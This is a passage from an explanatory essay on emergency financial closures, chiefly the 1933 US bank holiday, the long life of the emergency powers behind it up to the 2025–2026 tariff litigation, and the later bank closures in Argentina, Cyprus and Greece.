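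But the time limit did little to make the SEC check whether the ban was working. To extend the ban, the SEC had to find that the emergency still existed and that the order was still necessary. The SEC said in its extension order (Federal Register, 2008) that it had reevaluated the markets and remained concerned about sudden price swings, and it repeated that the ban was meant to restore confidence. It gave no evidence that the ban had restored confidence in its first two weeks, and did not mention the cost to investors who were still trading.

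A full study would have taken too long, but by 2 October the SEC had two weeks of prices for hundreds of shares covered by the ban and thousands of others. Comparing the two groups' bid-ask spreads would have shown whether trading in the covered shares was getting worse. The law required the SEC to decide again after ten business days but did not require this kind of evidence. The time limit therefore kept a costly order short but gave the SEC little reason to end it sooner.

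## The bank holiday of March 1933

At 1 a.m. on Monday 6 March 1933, a day and a half after taking office, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered every bank in the United States to stop doing business. He relied on a wartime statute that set no limit on how long the closure could last, unlike the law the SEC used to ban short selling in 2008. His order was due to lapse after four days, but he replaced it with one that had no end date. Even so, banks holding about 90 percent of the country's deposits were open again by 15 March, and customers were queuing to put money in. Thousands of smaller banks stayed shut for months, and some never reopened.

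### How Michigan's holiday spread the panic

Three weeks of state bank holidays, beginning in Michigan, came before the national one. Two groups of banks dominated Detroit, and both had been losing deposits since 1930. *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* (Awalt, 1969) describes an attempt to save one of them, the Union Guardian group. At the time, Francis Awalt was acting Comptroller of the Currency, the official who supervises national (federally chartered) banks. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal agency that lent to troubled banks, was willing to lend more if Henry Ford agreed that the new loan would be repaid before $7.5 million that his company had on deposit.

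On 13 February Ford refused. He said he would withdraw his money from the city's other big bank, about $25 million by Awalt's figure, if the group's trust company did not open the next day. Awalt listened in from Washington as Ford repeated the threat to a senator by telephone. Awalt told the officials meeting there that he would have to keep both groups' main banks shut the next day, because he could not let Ford withdraw his money before everyone else. At about 1 a.m. on the 14th, Governor William Comstock declared an eight-day statewide bank holiday. He later extended it, and it lasted until the national closure began.

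Awalt had opposed a holiday in Michigan because he was sure it would spread to other states, and it did. Depositors in Ohio could now see that a governor might freeze deposits overnight, so their safest course was to withdraw their money while Ohio's banks were still open. This was the magnet effect on a national scale. The governors of Ohio and Indiana publicly ruled out holidays. Maryland's governor saw no justification for the withdrawals in his state, but announced a holiday on 24 February to stop them. Many New York banks held balances for banks elsewhere, so the withdrawals strained them too.

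The rush for cash closely followed the closure of Michigan's banks. According to weekly figures in Silber's article for the New York Fed, currency in circulation had been steady for weeks and stood at $5.56 billion on 15 February, the day after the Michigan holiday began. By 8 March it had risen to $7.25 billion.

By the evening of 4 March, the banks of 28 states were closed, according to the Associated Press. Some or most banks were closed in ten more states, and banks in the other ten and the District of Columbia were limiting withdrawals. Historians give different totals for the state holidays, partly because some governors avoided the word "holiday". Indiana never declared one, but its banks could limit withdrawals to 0.1 percent of a deposit.

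### Why Hoover did not act

President Herbert Hoover had 18 days left in office when Michigan closed its banks. His advisers found a possible legal basis for a national bank holiday in the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which gave the president powers over foreign exchange and the hoarding of gold. Congress had passed the act for the war with Germany, but the country had long been at peace. Hoover's attorney general called this authority "a mere shoe string" and advised him to use it only if everybody consented and emergency legislation would follow.

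On the night of 2 March, Hoover was willing to close the banks for three days if Roosevelt promised to call Congress into session. Roosevelt replied that Hoover already had all the authority he needed and should declare a holiday until noon on Saturday 4 March, when Roosevelt would take over. He would promise nothing before then. Hoover's concern was reasonable, since a closure with no law to follow it might have ended as Michigan's had, and Roosevelt did not want responsibility for decisions he could not yet control. But during the delay, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lost more than $200 million in gold and $150 million in currency on 3 March alone.

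In June 1932, nine months before the bank holiday, a member of the Federal Reserve Board asked its lawyer, Walter Wyatt, for a memorandum on whether the government could restrict gold. The board's chairman, Eugene Meyer, told Wyatt to answer orally instead, because he feared that a nervous Hoover might use the power if he saw it in writing. Wyatt thought the Act gave the government that power. Roosevelt claimed to agree, but the bill he sent to Congress a week later began by approving what he had done under the Act. His lawyers evidently did not want to depend on the Act.

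No national order was coming, so officials spent the night of 3 March telephoning governors. Illinois would not close its banks unless New York did, and New York's governor wanted a proper request first. Gifford Pinchot of Pennsylvania, who was staying in Washington, did not answer his telephone or his door until somebody sent a fire engine to wake him. New York, Illinois and several other states declared holidays in time for Saturday morning, and none of the twelve Federal Reserve Banks opened.

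### From the proclamation to the reopening

On the morning of 4 March, before Roosevelt had closed the banks, Hoover's Treasury secretary, Ogden Mills, began planning how to reopen them. He and Awalt divided them into three classes. Class A banks could reopen at once, Class B banks needed help first, and Class C banks would stay shut unless reorganized. Awalt guessed that about 2,200 of the 5,938 national banks belonged in Class A. That evening Mills sent an outline to his successor, William Woodin, proposing that the president close every bank and then reopen the good ones in stages.

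Officials and leading bankers met on 5 March but agreed only that Roosevelt should declare a holiday. They gave him an edited version of a proclamation that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had drafted for Hoover. Roosevelt issued it early on 6 March, citing the 1917 Act. According to Financial History (2023), he also cited "unwarranted withdrawals of gold and currency" and speculation abroad. The proclamation barred banks from paying out deposits, making loans or doing any other business through Thursday 9 March, the day Congress was to meet.

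The hardest problem was how to give reopened banks enough cash. The Federal Reserve had to hold gold worth 40 percent of the notes it issued, and by 3 March the New York Fed's ratio had dropped to 24 percent. According to Jabaily, in *Bank Holiday of 1933*, the Treasury considered issuing scrip, a temporary substitute for money, and printed $10 million of it. Woodin dropped the idea, mainly because he doubted that people would accept the scrip at face value. Mills's group had a better plan ready by 2:30 a.m. on 7 March. Banks would borrow against their ordinary assets from the Federal Reserve, which would issue new notes that needed no gold backing.

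On 8 March examiners around the country telegraphed lists of national banks sorted into groups. A volunteer lawyer spent the night marking the sound ones on a map with coloured pins. These were well spread out but too few for business to resume. The Federal Reserve also announced that it would publish the names of people who had withdrawn gold since 1 February and not returned it, and people began to return gold.

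Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act on **9 March**, and Roosevelt signed it the same day, about nine hours after its introduction. Awalt, the only witness before the Senate committee, said he could open about 2,600 national banks without the law and 5,300 with it. Apart from a section on funding, the Act had four parts:

- Title I approved the closure and let the president regulate banking and gold during an emergency.
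- Title II let the Comptroller appoint a conservator to run a weak national bank, and made it harder for a few creditors to block a reorganization.
- Title III let banks raise capital by selling preferred stock, which the RFC could buy.
- Title IV created the emergency currency.

Lawmakers could move this fast partly because Awalt and Wyatt had drafted Title II and most of Title III months earlier. Awalt had kept both drafts locked away because they had no chance of passing.

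That night Roosevelt extended the holiday until he proclaimed otherwise. The order gave no end date, though Silber describes it as a three-day extension, which is how long it lasted for the first banks to reopen. On 10 March Roosevelt authorized the Treasury secretary to license the roughly 7,000 banks in the Federal Reserve System to reopen. State officials would decide which of the other 11,000 could reopen.

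On 11 March Roosevelt announced a schedule for reopening the banks, although officials had not finished choosing which ones would open. He also read Awalt a draft of the radio talk he would give the next day. Awalt warned him that a few unsound banks might reopen because of the hurry. Roosevelt replied sharply that only sound banks would open.

An estimated 60 million people heard Roosevelt's talk on Sunday 12 March. He explained in plain language why the banks had closed and how they would reopen, and assured listeners that their money was safer in a reopened bank than under a mattress. Licensed banks reopened in the twelve Federal Reserve cities on 13 March, in some 250 other cities with clearing houses (where banks settle payments with each other) on 14 March, and elsewhere from 15 March.

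### What people could do while the banks were closed

The proclamation let the Treasury secretary make exceptions. Dighe's *Saving Private Capitalism* notes that these could include special accounts for new deposits, which officials hoped would draw hoarded cash back into the banks. Money already in ordinary accounts stayed there. The Treasury also issued rules to keep food moving.

Most people seem to have managed for a week. Shops gave more credit and railways promised not to leave travelers stranded. In the Bronx, 28 people convicted of traffic offences spent a day in jail rather than pay $2 to $5 in cash. A longer closure would have been much harder to bear, because shopkeepers also had to pay their suppliers.

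### How many banks reopened

Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer traced the commercial banks one by one in *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* (2023). The first three rows of this table come from their paper and the last two from Silber and Dighe, so the rows do not add up exactly.

| Date in 1933 | Banks |
|---|---|
| 6 March | 16,790 in business before the closure |
| After the first week of reopening | About 10,000 fully reopened |
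| End of March | 11,793 fully reopened; 1,685 open with restrictions |
| 12 April | 4,215 still closed, with deposits of nearly $4 billion |
| End of December | 14,440 open; about 1,900 still unlicensed, with deposits of $1.2 billion |

The number of banks that never reopened is less certain. Jabaily puts it at about 4,000, but Jaremski and colleagues count just under 4,000 that either closed for good or needed substantial new capital before they could reopen. Many closed banks could still be saved. According to Dighe, only 303 of the 1,417 Federal Reserve member banks still shut on 16 March ended in receivership or liquidation.

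Depositors brought back cash quickly. By 29 March the currency in circulation had fallen by $1.18 billion, about two-thirds of what people had withdrawn since early February.

The New York Stock Exchange, which had closed along with the banks, reopened on 15 March. The Dow Jones Industrial Average rose 15.34 percent from its level on 3 March. Eight trading days would normally have passed in between, so Silber checked whether the rise was unusual for a period that long. The Dow's typical daily move that winter was 2.48 percent, which implies a typical eight-day move of 2.48 × √8, or about 7 percent. The rise was 14.27 percent on the continuously compounded scale he used, roughly twice the typical eight-day move. Investors plainly welcomed something that had happened during the closure, but the test can't show what it was.

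### Depositors whose banks had no license

The holiday did not end in March for customers of unlicensed banks. About half the states let some banks open with limits on withdrawals. Massachusetts at first limited withdrawals to $10, and only for food, fuel and medicine. New deposits were usually exempt, so customers might be able to spend wages they had just deposited but not their earlier savings.

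A national bank without a license went to a conservator, who could spend months deciding what its assets were worth. In his outline of 4 March, Mills had already accepted that depositors at some banks might have to take less than they were owed. Many small towns had no open bank for months, and the president of Sears, Roebuck warned of a "continuing paralysis of business" in rural areas. In Detroit, where banks had closed in February, officials had to create a new bank and use it to pay out much of the frozen money with the RFC's help. Another new bank, which the Fords controlled, did not open until August.

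### Why depositors came back

Officials had from Thursday's vote until Monday morning to judge the first banks, and they used existing records rather than new examinations. George Norris, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, had 800 examination reports to get through that weekend. Instead of going through them, he and the president of a large local bank listed the banks they both thought were sound. Any explanation of the holiday's success has to account for why such a hasty process was followed by deposits rather than another run.

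Silber argues that the government had in effect guaranteed every deposit in the banks it reopened, so the examinations hardly mattered. The Federal Reserve could now supply as much cash as depositors might demand, but its regional banks worried about losing money on the loans. On 11 March Woodin sent the head of the New York Fed a telegram in which Roosevelt promised to ask Congress to cover such losses. The public didn't know about the telegram, but the New York Times reported on 13 March that some bankers thought the government was guaranteeing deposits "not officially but morally". Roosevelt also told his radio audience that the new currency was on its way.

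A guarantee would have worked however little time the examiners had, which is a strong point in Silber's favor. Banks needed little of the new currency, which is consistent with depositors believing in the guarantee, but also with them simply believing the banks were sound. Silber concedes that most Americans never saw the newspaper reports he cites.

Dighe thinks the review of the banks did more to restore confidence, even though it was rushed and often wrong. People knew that officials were checking the banks and had little reason to doubt that a few days was enough. Even the Wall Street Journal and Business Week did not question the results. The rush therefore did no harm as long as people didn't notice it. But a few prominent failures in the first week could have destroyed this confidence, and the Federal Reserve's cash was the main protection against them.

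Officials used the two together when they licensed Bank of America. The California bank had more than $600 million in deposits, and in July 1932 an examiner had warned that it would be in jeopardy if economic conditions and its management did not change. A newer report did not show it to be insolvent. Awalt thought that keeping it shut would be disastrous for the whole country west of Chicago, but he would not open it without a promise of support from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. John Calkins, who headed the San Francisco Fed, resisted until about 2 a.m. Washington time. In Dighe's account, Woodin asked Calkins whether he would take responsibility for keeping Bank of America closed, and when Calkins said no, Woodin told him it would open.

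Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2021), in *The Logic and Legitimacy of Bank Supervision*, offer a better explanation of how officials could judge thousands of banks in a few days. They argue that federal supervisors had identified troubled banks throughout the crises of the early 1930s but lacked the power to close them. The holiday gave them that power, and because they kept some banks shut, people could believe Roosevelt when he vouched for the rest. On this view, officials already knew a good deal about the banks' condition when the holiday began. Examiners normally visited national banks twice a year, and Awalt could estimate the size of Class A before the review had begun. The argument is weaker for the 11,000 banks that only the states supervised, and conditions had changed quickly since the last examinations.

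Jaremski and colleagues found that decisions about which banks to reopen reflected the banks' condition. Larger banks and those with more cash and capital were more likely to reopen in March. Using the banks' mid-1932 balance sheets and other local information, their statistical model classified about 77 percent of the decisions correctly. Guessing that every bank would reopen would have been right 69 percent of the time. Some of the model's errors may be due to arbitrary or political choices, but officials also knew things that weren't in the balance sheets. The model predicted that Harriman National Bank in New York would reopen early. Officials kept it closed, and a court convicted its president of fraud the following year.

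Still, a great many unsound banks reopened, as Jesse Jones, who ran the RFC, later admitted. In September 1933 he told a meeting of bankers that half the banks represented there were insolvent. The RFC eventually put $1.17 billion into 6,105 banks, so the government did much of the repair work after the holiday.

Wigmore (1987), in *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run on the Dollar?*, argues that the main problem was gold. People expected Roosevelt to devalue the dollar and wanted gold before he did, and the new restrictions stopped them from getting it. This explanation does not depend on bank examinations, and it helps explain why the New York Fed was in such trouble. But during the panic the Federal Reserve lost $563 million in gold, while the public withdrew about $1.8 billion in currency. A ban on withdrawing gold would not have persuaded people to redeposit ordinary banknotes.

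These explanations fit together fairly well. The emergency currency protected the reopened banks from another run, the examiners' knowledge kept at least some of the worst banks closed, and Roosevelt told people about both in his talk. Michigan's banks were closed for almost three weeks before the national holiday without any of this, and the state had no new source of cash and no agreed plan for reopening them. The comparison is imperfect, because closing every bank also removed the reason to withdraw money from states that were still open. But a national closure alone could only have stopped withdrawals while it lasted. Officials had to use that time to give depositors a reason to leave their money in the banks afterwards.

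### The lasting effect of a bank's reopening date

Roosevelt did not want the staged reopening to hurt the banks that had to wait, so he told listeners that a bank that opened later in the week would be "in exactly the same status" as one that opened on Monday. Jaremski and colleagues found that depositors treated a late opening as a bad sign anyway.

Banks that reopened quickly gained deposits relative to similar or stronger banks that reopened days or weeks later. NBER's *Lessons from the Federal Bank Holiday of 1933* compares national banks that reopened in March with those that reopened afterwards, and finds a gap in deposits of about 40 percent in 1933 and 30 to 40 percent every year from 1934 to 1940. Some of this could be habit, since customers who opened accounts elsewhere while waiting might never have moved them back. But if depositors had fully believed in the guarantee Silber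 describes, they would have had little reason to care which bank reopened first, so the result is some evidence against his account.

The delay did less damage to the surrounding area than to the banks themselves. Counties whose banks reopened slowly lost deposits to other counties, but Jaremski and colleagues found no measurable difference in how fast their retail sales, wholesale trade or manufacturing recovered. They conclude that governments need not rescue every bank on equal terms just to avoid singling out the weak ones. This is useful evidence against a common argument for blanket rescues, although comparing counties cannot show the holiday's effect on the whole country. The owners of a sound bank that officials happened to reach late could still lose from the delay.

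### The holiday in seven parts

| Part | Bank holiday of March 1933 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The president's finding that withdrawals of gold and currency had created a national emergency |
| Decision-maker | The president, under the 1917 Act |
| Scope | All banking business nationwide, with exceptions the Treasury secretary could grant |
| Time limit | Thursday 9 March under the first order; none under the second |
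| Renewal | By a second proclamation on 9 March |
| Restart | Bank by bank, under licenses from the Treasury or state officials, in stages from 13 March |
| Review | Congress approved the closure three days after it began; banks refused a license had no appeals process |

The first time limit was useful even though Roosevelt did not keep to it. It gave the officials drafting the bill a deadline, and it expired on the day Congress met, so legislators could vote on the closure almost at once. But they had little chance to examine the bill, and the emergency powers in Title I did not lapse when the banks reopened. Later presidents used the 1917 Act for purposes unrelated to bank runs.

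The second order might have been more dangerous in other circumstances, because it let Roosevelt keep the banks closed for as long as he liked. He had strong reasons to hurry, since every day without banks hurt businesses across the country, but that pressure eased once the large banks were open. Awalt then told Woodin that they should be "very rigid" about licensing the rest. This was sensible for the safety of the banking system, but it left the remaining depositors waiting with no set date.

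## The emergency powers that outlived the bank holiday

Most American banks were open again by the end of March 1933, but the national emergency that Roosevelt had declared to close them kept its legal force until September 1978. Roosevelt and later presidents also used the law behind the closure, Section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act, to freeze foreign property, restrict consumer credit, limit American investment abroad and tax imports. In 1977 Congress replaced it for peacetime use with a power that lapses each year unless the president renews it, which takes little more than a notice.

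### What Congress changed in 1933

The Emergency Banking Act expanded section 5(b) so that the president could use it in any national emergency he declared, in peace as well as war, and could apply it to transactions wholly within the United States, which the 1917 version had excluded. The House Committee on International Relations' *Trading With the Enemy Act* (1977), a report on reforming the law, notes that members of Congress recognized in 1933 that presidents should not normally have such powers in peacetime. But Congress set no end date for the power or for the emergency.

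A president did not have to show that a new order was related to the emergency he relied on. As long as one emergency declaration remained in force, he could use section 5(b) for any purpose its wording allowed.

### From gold to imports

The first new use of the emergency power was still related to bank runs. On 5 April 1933 Roosevelt ordered people to hand in their gold coins, bullion and gold certificates by 1 May, citing the March emergency and the newly widened section 5(b). They could keep $100 worth and any rare coins, and received $20.67 an ounce in other money. On 20 April he also restricted gold exports. Demand for gold had helped to drain the New York Fed in March, so there was some reason to fear another rush.

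But the banks were already open, and the gold orders soon served a different purpose. In January 1934 the government raised the official price of gold to $35 an ounce, which cut the dollar's value in gold by 41 percent. Someone who had handed in ten ounces for $206.70 missed a gain of about $143, which went to the government. Americans could not freely own gold again until the end of 1974.

In 1940 and 1941 Roosevelt used section 5(b) to freeze the American assets of countries under German occupation, so that the occupiers could not force the owners to withdraw them. In August 1941 he used it to slow inflation by restricting consumer credit. Section 5(b) covered "banking institutions", and his order treated a shop that sold durable goods on credit as one. The House committee thought this went beyond the law, but Congress approved it afterwards, as it had approved the asset freezes.

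Days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Congress added a power to "regulate" the "importation" of property in which foreigners had an interest. Its main aim was to strengthen the freezes. The new power had nothing to do with the bank holiday, but the 1933 amendment allowed presidents to use it in peacetime too.

President Harry Truman declared another emergency in December 1950, during the Korean War, and it became the basis for embargoes on China, Cuba and other communist countries. On 1 January 1968 President Lyndon Johnson used the same declaration, by then 17 years old, to limit how much American companies could invest abroad. The fighting in Korea had stopped in 1953. Johnson wanted to stop dollars from leaving the country, which slightly resembled the gold problem of 1933, but there was no run on the banks. The limits lasted until 1974.

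On 15 August 1971, President Richard Nixon declared a new emergency and put a 10 percent surcharge on most imports. The United States was paying out more abroad than it took in, and he wanted other countries to raise the value of their currencies against the dollar. A Michigan Law Review article, *Yoshida International, Inc. v. United States* (1975), explains that if he had simply devalued the dollar, other countries might have devalued too. The other countries agreed to new exchange rates in December, and he ended the surcharge.

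Nixon's proclamation cited two tariff laws and did not mention section 5(b). The government turned to that provision only after an importer sued. In his dissent in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a Supreme Court case about more recent tariffs, Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested that Nixon had not cited section 5(b) because he did not want to imply that America's allies were enemies.

That importer, Yoshida, had brought zippers from Japan into New York within two weeks of the announcement. The Customs Court ruled in 1974 that Nixon had exceeded his powers, but an appeals court reversed the decision the next year. In *United States v. Yoshida International, Inc.*, Chief Judge Markey (1975) upheld the surcharge as a way to regulate imports in an emergency, noting that it was temporary and stayed within rates Congress had authorized. The surcharge had lasted less than five months,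 but the courts took until 1975 to settle whether it was legal. Unlike shareholders in a suspended company, however, importers had paid money they could sue to recover.

### The emergency that nobody had ended

In 1973 the Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency set out to learn what would happen if the old emergencies ended. Its staff first had to find out which powers depended on them, because nobody in the government had a complete list. The committee's *Summary of Emergency Power Statutes* (1973) reported that the United States had been in a declared emergency since 9 March 1933, the day the Emergency Banking Act became law. Four declarations were still in force: Roosevelt's, Truman's, and two by Nixon, one made during a postal strike in 1970 and the other in 1971.

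Together they activated 470 provisions of federal law, under which a president could seize property, take over transport and communications, and restrict travel. The committee's co-chairmen, Frank Church and Charles Mathias, wrote that this was "enough authority to rule the country without reference to normal constitutional processes". Presidents had left hundreds of these powers unused, so the country was not under anything like martial law. But only presidential restraint kept them unused, and the committee believed no emergency remained to justify them.

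### How Congress repaired the law

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the powers that depended on existing emergency declarations after a two-year delay, and set rules for new declarations. The president must name the laws he intends to use. An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless he announces in the preceding 90 days that it will continue. Congress could end one sooner by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but the president does not sign.

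The 1976 Act temporarily exempted section 5(b) because so many policies at the time relied on it. The next year, Congress limited section 5(b) to declared wars and created a narrower peacetime power in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The table compares the old power with IEEPA as it has worked since 1985, when Congress changed its own procedure for ending an emergency.

| Part | Section 5(b), 1933 to 1977 | IEEPA, since 1985 |
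|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A war, or any national emergency the president declared | A declared emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad |
| Decision-maker | The president | The president |
| Scope | Banking, gold and foreign exchange, including domestic transactions; from 1941, also property with a foreign interest | Foreign exchange and property with a foreign interest, but not purely domestic transactions |
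| Time limit | None | One year |
| Renewal | Unnecessary | A yearly notice from the president, with no maximum |
| Restart | The president lifts the controls, or Congress passes a law | The emergency lapses, the president ends it, or Congress passes a joint resolution |
| Review | Courts, but no regular check by Congress | Courts, reports to Congress and a possible vote to end the emergency |

IEEPA also requires a new declaration for each new threat, so a president can no longer do what Johnson did in 1968. But Congress let existing uses of section 5(b) continue as long as the president found each year that they were in the national interest. The House Committee on International Relations admitted that few of these uses responded to a current emergency, and said applying the new rules would in effect end them all. It preferred to improve the rules for the future without a fight over the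 Cuban embargo.

Presidents could even tighten these old controls. When the Treasury restricted spending on travel to Cuba in 1982, the Justice Department argued that the exemption allowed it, and in 1984 the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four.

### How Congress lost its simple majority

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let either chamber of Congress overrule a decision to let a foreigner stay in the country. The Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. A concurrent resolution never goes to the president, so Congress could no longer rely on one to end an emergency.

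In 1985 Congress therefore switched to a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The original rule had required only a simple majority in each chamber. Now, if the president vetoes the resolution, Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes.

The difference mattered in 2019, after President Donald Trump declared an emergency to help pay for a wall on the Mexican border. He did not invoke IEEPA, but the same rules for ending the emergency applied. The House and the Senate both voted to end it, which would have been enough under the 1976 Act. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds it needed to override him.

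Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, found that presidents had declared 69 emergencies under IEEPA by 15 January 2024, and that 39 were still in force. Such emergencies often last nearly a decade. President Jimmy Carter declared the first in November 1979, after Iranians took American embassy staff hostage. The hostages came home in 1981, but the emergency was still in force in February 2026, by which time it had lasted longer than the one declared in 1933.

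An emergency can last for decades without being neglected. Most IEEPA orders impose sanctions, and there may be good reasons to keep sanctions on a hostile government that long. But the House committee said in 1977 that emergencies are "by their nature rare and brief". Some experts now regard the yearly renewals as a formality, and Casey and colleagues report that Congress did not try to end any IEEPA emergency until 2023.

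### The tariffs of 2025

IEEPA kept the words about regulating imports that Congress had added to section 5(b) in 1941, but for 47 years no president used them to impose a tariff. In early 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used IEEPA to tax imports, first from Canada, Mexico and China and then from every trading partner. The rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent within months. Small businesses and 12 states sued over the tariffs.

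On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them, which the Constitution gives to Congress. When Congress had let presidents set tariffs, it had said so plainly and added limits. The Trade Act of 1974, for example, allows a temporary surcharge of up to 15 percent for 150 days. The Court did not think that *Yoshida*, a single and carefully limited lower-court ruling, had settled the meaning of the words.

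The six justices disagreed about part of the reasoning. Roberts and two others also relied on the principle that Congress must speak clearly when it hands over such an important power. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough.

Kavanaugh, writing for the three dissenters, found it odd that a president could block every import from China but not charge a $1 tariff on one. He also argued that Congress must have known about Nixon's surcharge when it reused the same words in 1977. It certainly did, since the House committee described the case in its report. But the committee also complained there that presidents had turned section 5(b) into "something quite different from what was envisioned in 1917", so the report is weak evidence that Congress approved.

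The point about embargoes is harder to answer. Roberts replied that tariffs are different in kind because they raise revenue. That revenue is also likely to make an emergency last longer, because a president has more reason to renew one that brings in money than one that only stops trade. The government told the Court that the tariffs were projected to cut deficits by $4 trillion.

The Court did not decide whether trade deficits were an emergency, and the government argued that no court could review that question. On the day of the ruling, Trump imposed a new surcharge under the Trade Act of 1974, which limits such surcharges to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

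### Abuse, drift or delegation

Congress gave away much of this power knowingly. The Senate Special Committee rejected the charge that presidents had usurped it, because Congress had passed the 470 provisions through its normal procedures. Congress also approved several of Roosevelt's actions afterward, and Kavanaugh notes that Nixon's surcharge was generally popular in Congress. According to Casey and colleagues, Congress has often directed presidents to use IEEPA for sanctions since 1977, which is stronger evidence of consent than silence would be.

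The emergencies' long duration does not show that Congress wanted them to last. Members approved the bank holiday in a panic, and the banking emergency continued into the 1970s by default, with no sign that anyone had later decided it should. The committee that sent the reform bill to the Senate (1976) blamed Congress for failing to set up a proper way to handle emergencies and for deferring to presidents. Since 1985, inaction has been even weaker evidence of consent, because a majority that wants to end an emergency may not be able to.

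Some presidents stretched the law, most clearly when Roosevelt treated shops as banks and Johnson used the Korean emergency to restrict investment. The 2025 tariffs also went beyond IEEPA, though an appeals court had accepted a similar argument in 1975 and three justices accepted it in 2026. Overall, the record is better described as Congress delegating powers whose use then drifted from their original purpose than as abuse, but that drift made the abuses easier.

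In 1977 the law professor Stanley Metzger testified that the power itself should expire after perhaps three or four years. A president who wanted to keep it would then have had to persuade Congress, whereas today Congress has to overcome the president's veto to end it. The House Committee on International Relations declined to put a fixed limit even on individual emergencies, because it wanted presidents to have the flexibility to respond to unforeseen events.

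Yet the same committee insisted that the law on export controls keep expiring, so that Congress would review it regularly. That law had already lapsed several times, and four times presidents had used section 5(b) to keep the controls going. Metzger's proposal would therefore have worked only if presidents had no other open-ended power to use when this one expired. Export controls now rest on a separate law, which the government used against two AI models in June 2026.

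## Closures in other countries: extensions and conflicts of interest

In March 1933 American officials had a plan for reopening the banks, and the Federal Reserve could supply the cash. Argentina, Cyprus and Greece could not count on having a plan or the cash when they later stopped people from withdrawing their money, and in all three countries the stop lasted more than twice as long as first announced. The market closures in Hong Kong in 1987 and London in 2022 involved conflicts of interest, because the people who halted trading, or their employers, had their own interests at stake.

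### Three stops and their first deadlines

In Argentina the banks stayed open on most days but could pay out very little cash. Cyprus and Greece closed their banks completely and then reopened them with limits.

| | Argentina | Cyprus | Greece |
|---|---|---|---|
| First announcement | Withdrawal limits for 90 days from 3 December 2001 | Banks closed through 20 March 2013 | Banks closed from 28 June to 6 July 2015 |
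| Actual length | 12 months, including a full closure of about a week in April 2002 | 12 days, from 16 to 27 March | 22 days, from 28 June to 19 July |
| Cash limit | At first 250 pesos a week, then worth $250 | €300 a day after reopening | €60 a day during the closure, €420 a week after it |
| Other controls | Limits on transfers abroad; a freeze on fixed-term deposits | Limits on transfers, cheques and cash taken abroad | Limits on transfers abroad and on opening accounts |
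| End of the last controls | Mostly during 2003 | April 2015 | September 2019 |

Since 1991 Argentina had promised to exchange any peso for a dollar, and most of its bank deposits were in dollars. By late 2001 savers were emptying their accounts because they expected the government to break that promise and default on its debts. The economy minister, Domingo Cavallo, limited cash withdrawals but let people keep paying by card, cheque or transfer within the country. He meant the limits to last only until the government had exchanged its debts for cheaper ones.

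Argentina's withdrawal limits slowed the loss of cash but did not solve its other problems. The International Monetary Fund withheld a loan, the president resigned on 20 December 2001 after deadly riots, and the government stopped paying its debts. In early 2002 the government abandoned the fixed exchange rate and converted dollar deposits into pesos at 1.40 to the dollar. A $10,000 deposit became 14,000 pesos, plus an adjustment for inflation. By the middle of the year a dollar cost more than 3.50 pesos, so 14,000 pesos bought less than $4,000. These losses showed that savers had been right to try to withdraw their money in November, and gave everyone else more reason to do the same.

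In February 2002 Argentina's Supreme Court ruled against the limits on withdrawals, and the run on the banks continued as savers who could afford a lawyer obtained court orders for their money. In April the central bank closed every bank without naming a reopening date, and Congress passed a law that made such orders harder to use. The government lifted the limits on ordinary accounts that December, after the peso had steadied and deposits had begun to grow again.

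Cyprus closed its banks in March 2013 so that it could tax deposits before people withdrew them, but the plan failed within days. Its two largest banks had lost billions of euros on Greek government bonds, and the government could not afford to rescue them. On Saturday 16 March, the euro area's finance ministers agreed to lend Cyprus €10 billion on condition that it tax bank deposits. The rate was 6.75 percent on deposits up to €100,000, which deposit insurance was supposed to protect, and 9.9 percent above that.

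Parliament rejected the tax on 19 March without any votes in favour. The European Central Bank (ECB) then said it would allow emergency lending to the banks only until the 25th. Early on the 25th, ministers agreed on a second plan, which spared deposits up to €100,000. The plan wound up the second-largest bank and made large depositors pay for the rescue of the largest, the Bank of Cyprus. The banks reopened three days later.

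After the closure, Cyprus imposed controls on moving money, at first for seven days, but the last of them stayed for two years. Large depositors at the Bank of Cyprus did not learn until July that they would lose 47.5 percent of their uninsured money. Small savers had seen ministers agree to tax insured deposits and might reasonably have wondered if they would do it again. Without controls, anyone worried could have moved their euros to a German bank in an afternoon.

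Greece's talks with its creditors collapsed in late June 2015, and savers rushed to withdraw cash. *Greece shutters its banks after the ECB turns off the taps* (Smith, 2015) reported that the European Central Bank had refused to raise an emergency credit line to cover the withdrawals. According to *Greek government imposes capital controls* (2015), by the law firm Reed Smith, the government closed the banks until the day after a referendum on the creditors' terms and let the finance minister shorten or extend the closure.

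The minister extended the Greek bank closure repeatedly. By 8 July bank officials thought their cash would last only until the 13th, according to GTP's *Greek Banks to Remain Closed Until Monday, July 13* (2015). They doubted that the banks could keep letting depositors withdraw even €60 a day without a deal and more help from the ECB. Voters had rejected the creditors' terms, but the government accepted a similar deal on 13 July. The ECB then allowed more lending, and the banks reopened on the 20th.

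The new limit of €420 a week was seven times the old daily limit of €60, so people could get no more cash than before, though they no longer had to queue every day. IBTimes UK's *Capital controls to remain when Greek banks reopen* lists some exceptions, such as transfers of up to €5,000 a quarter for students abroad. The deal had given the banks cash, but they still had many bad loans and did not raise the capital they needed until the end of the year. Savers also had some reason to fear that Greece would leave the euro and repay them in a weaker currency.

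### Why the deadlines slipped

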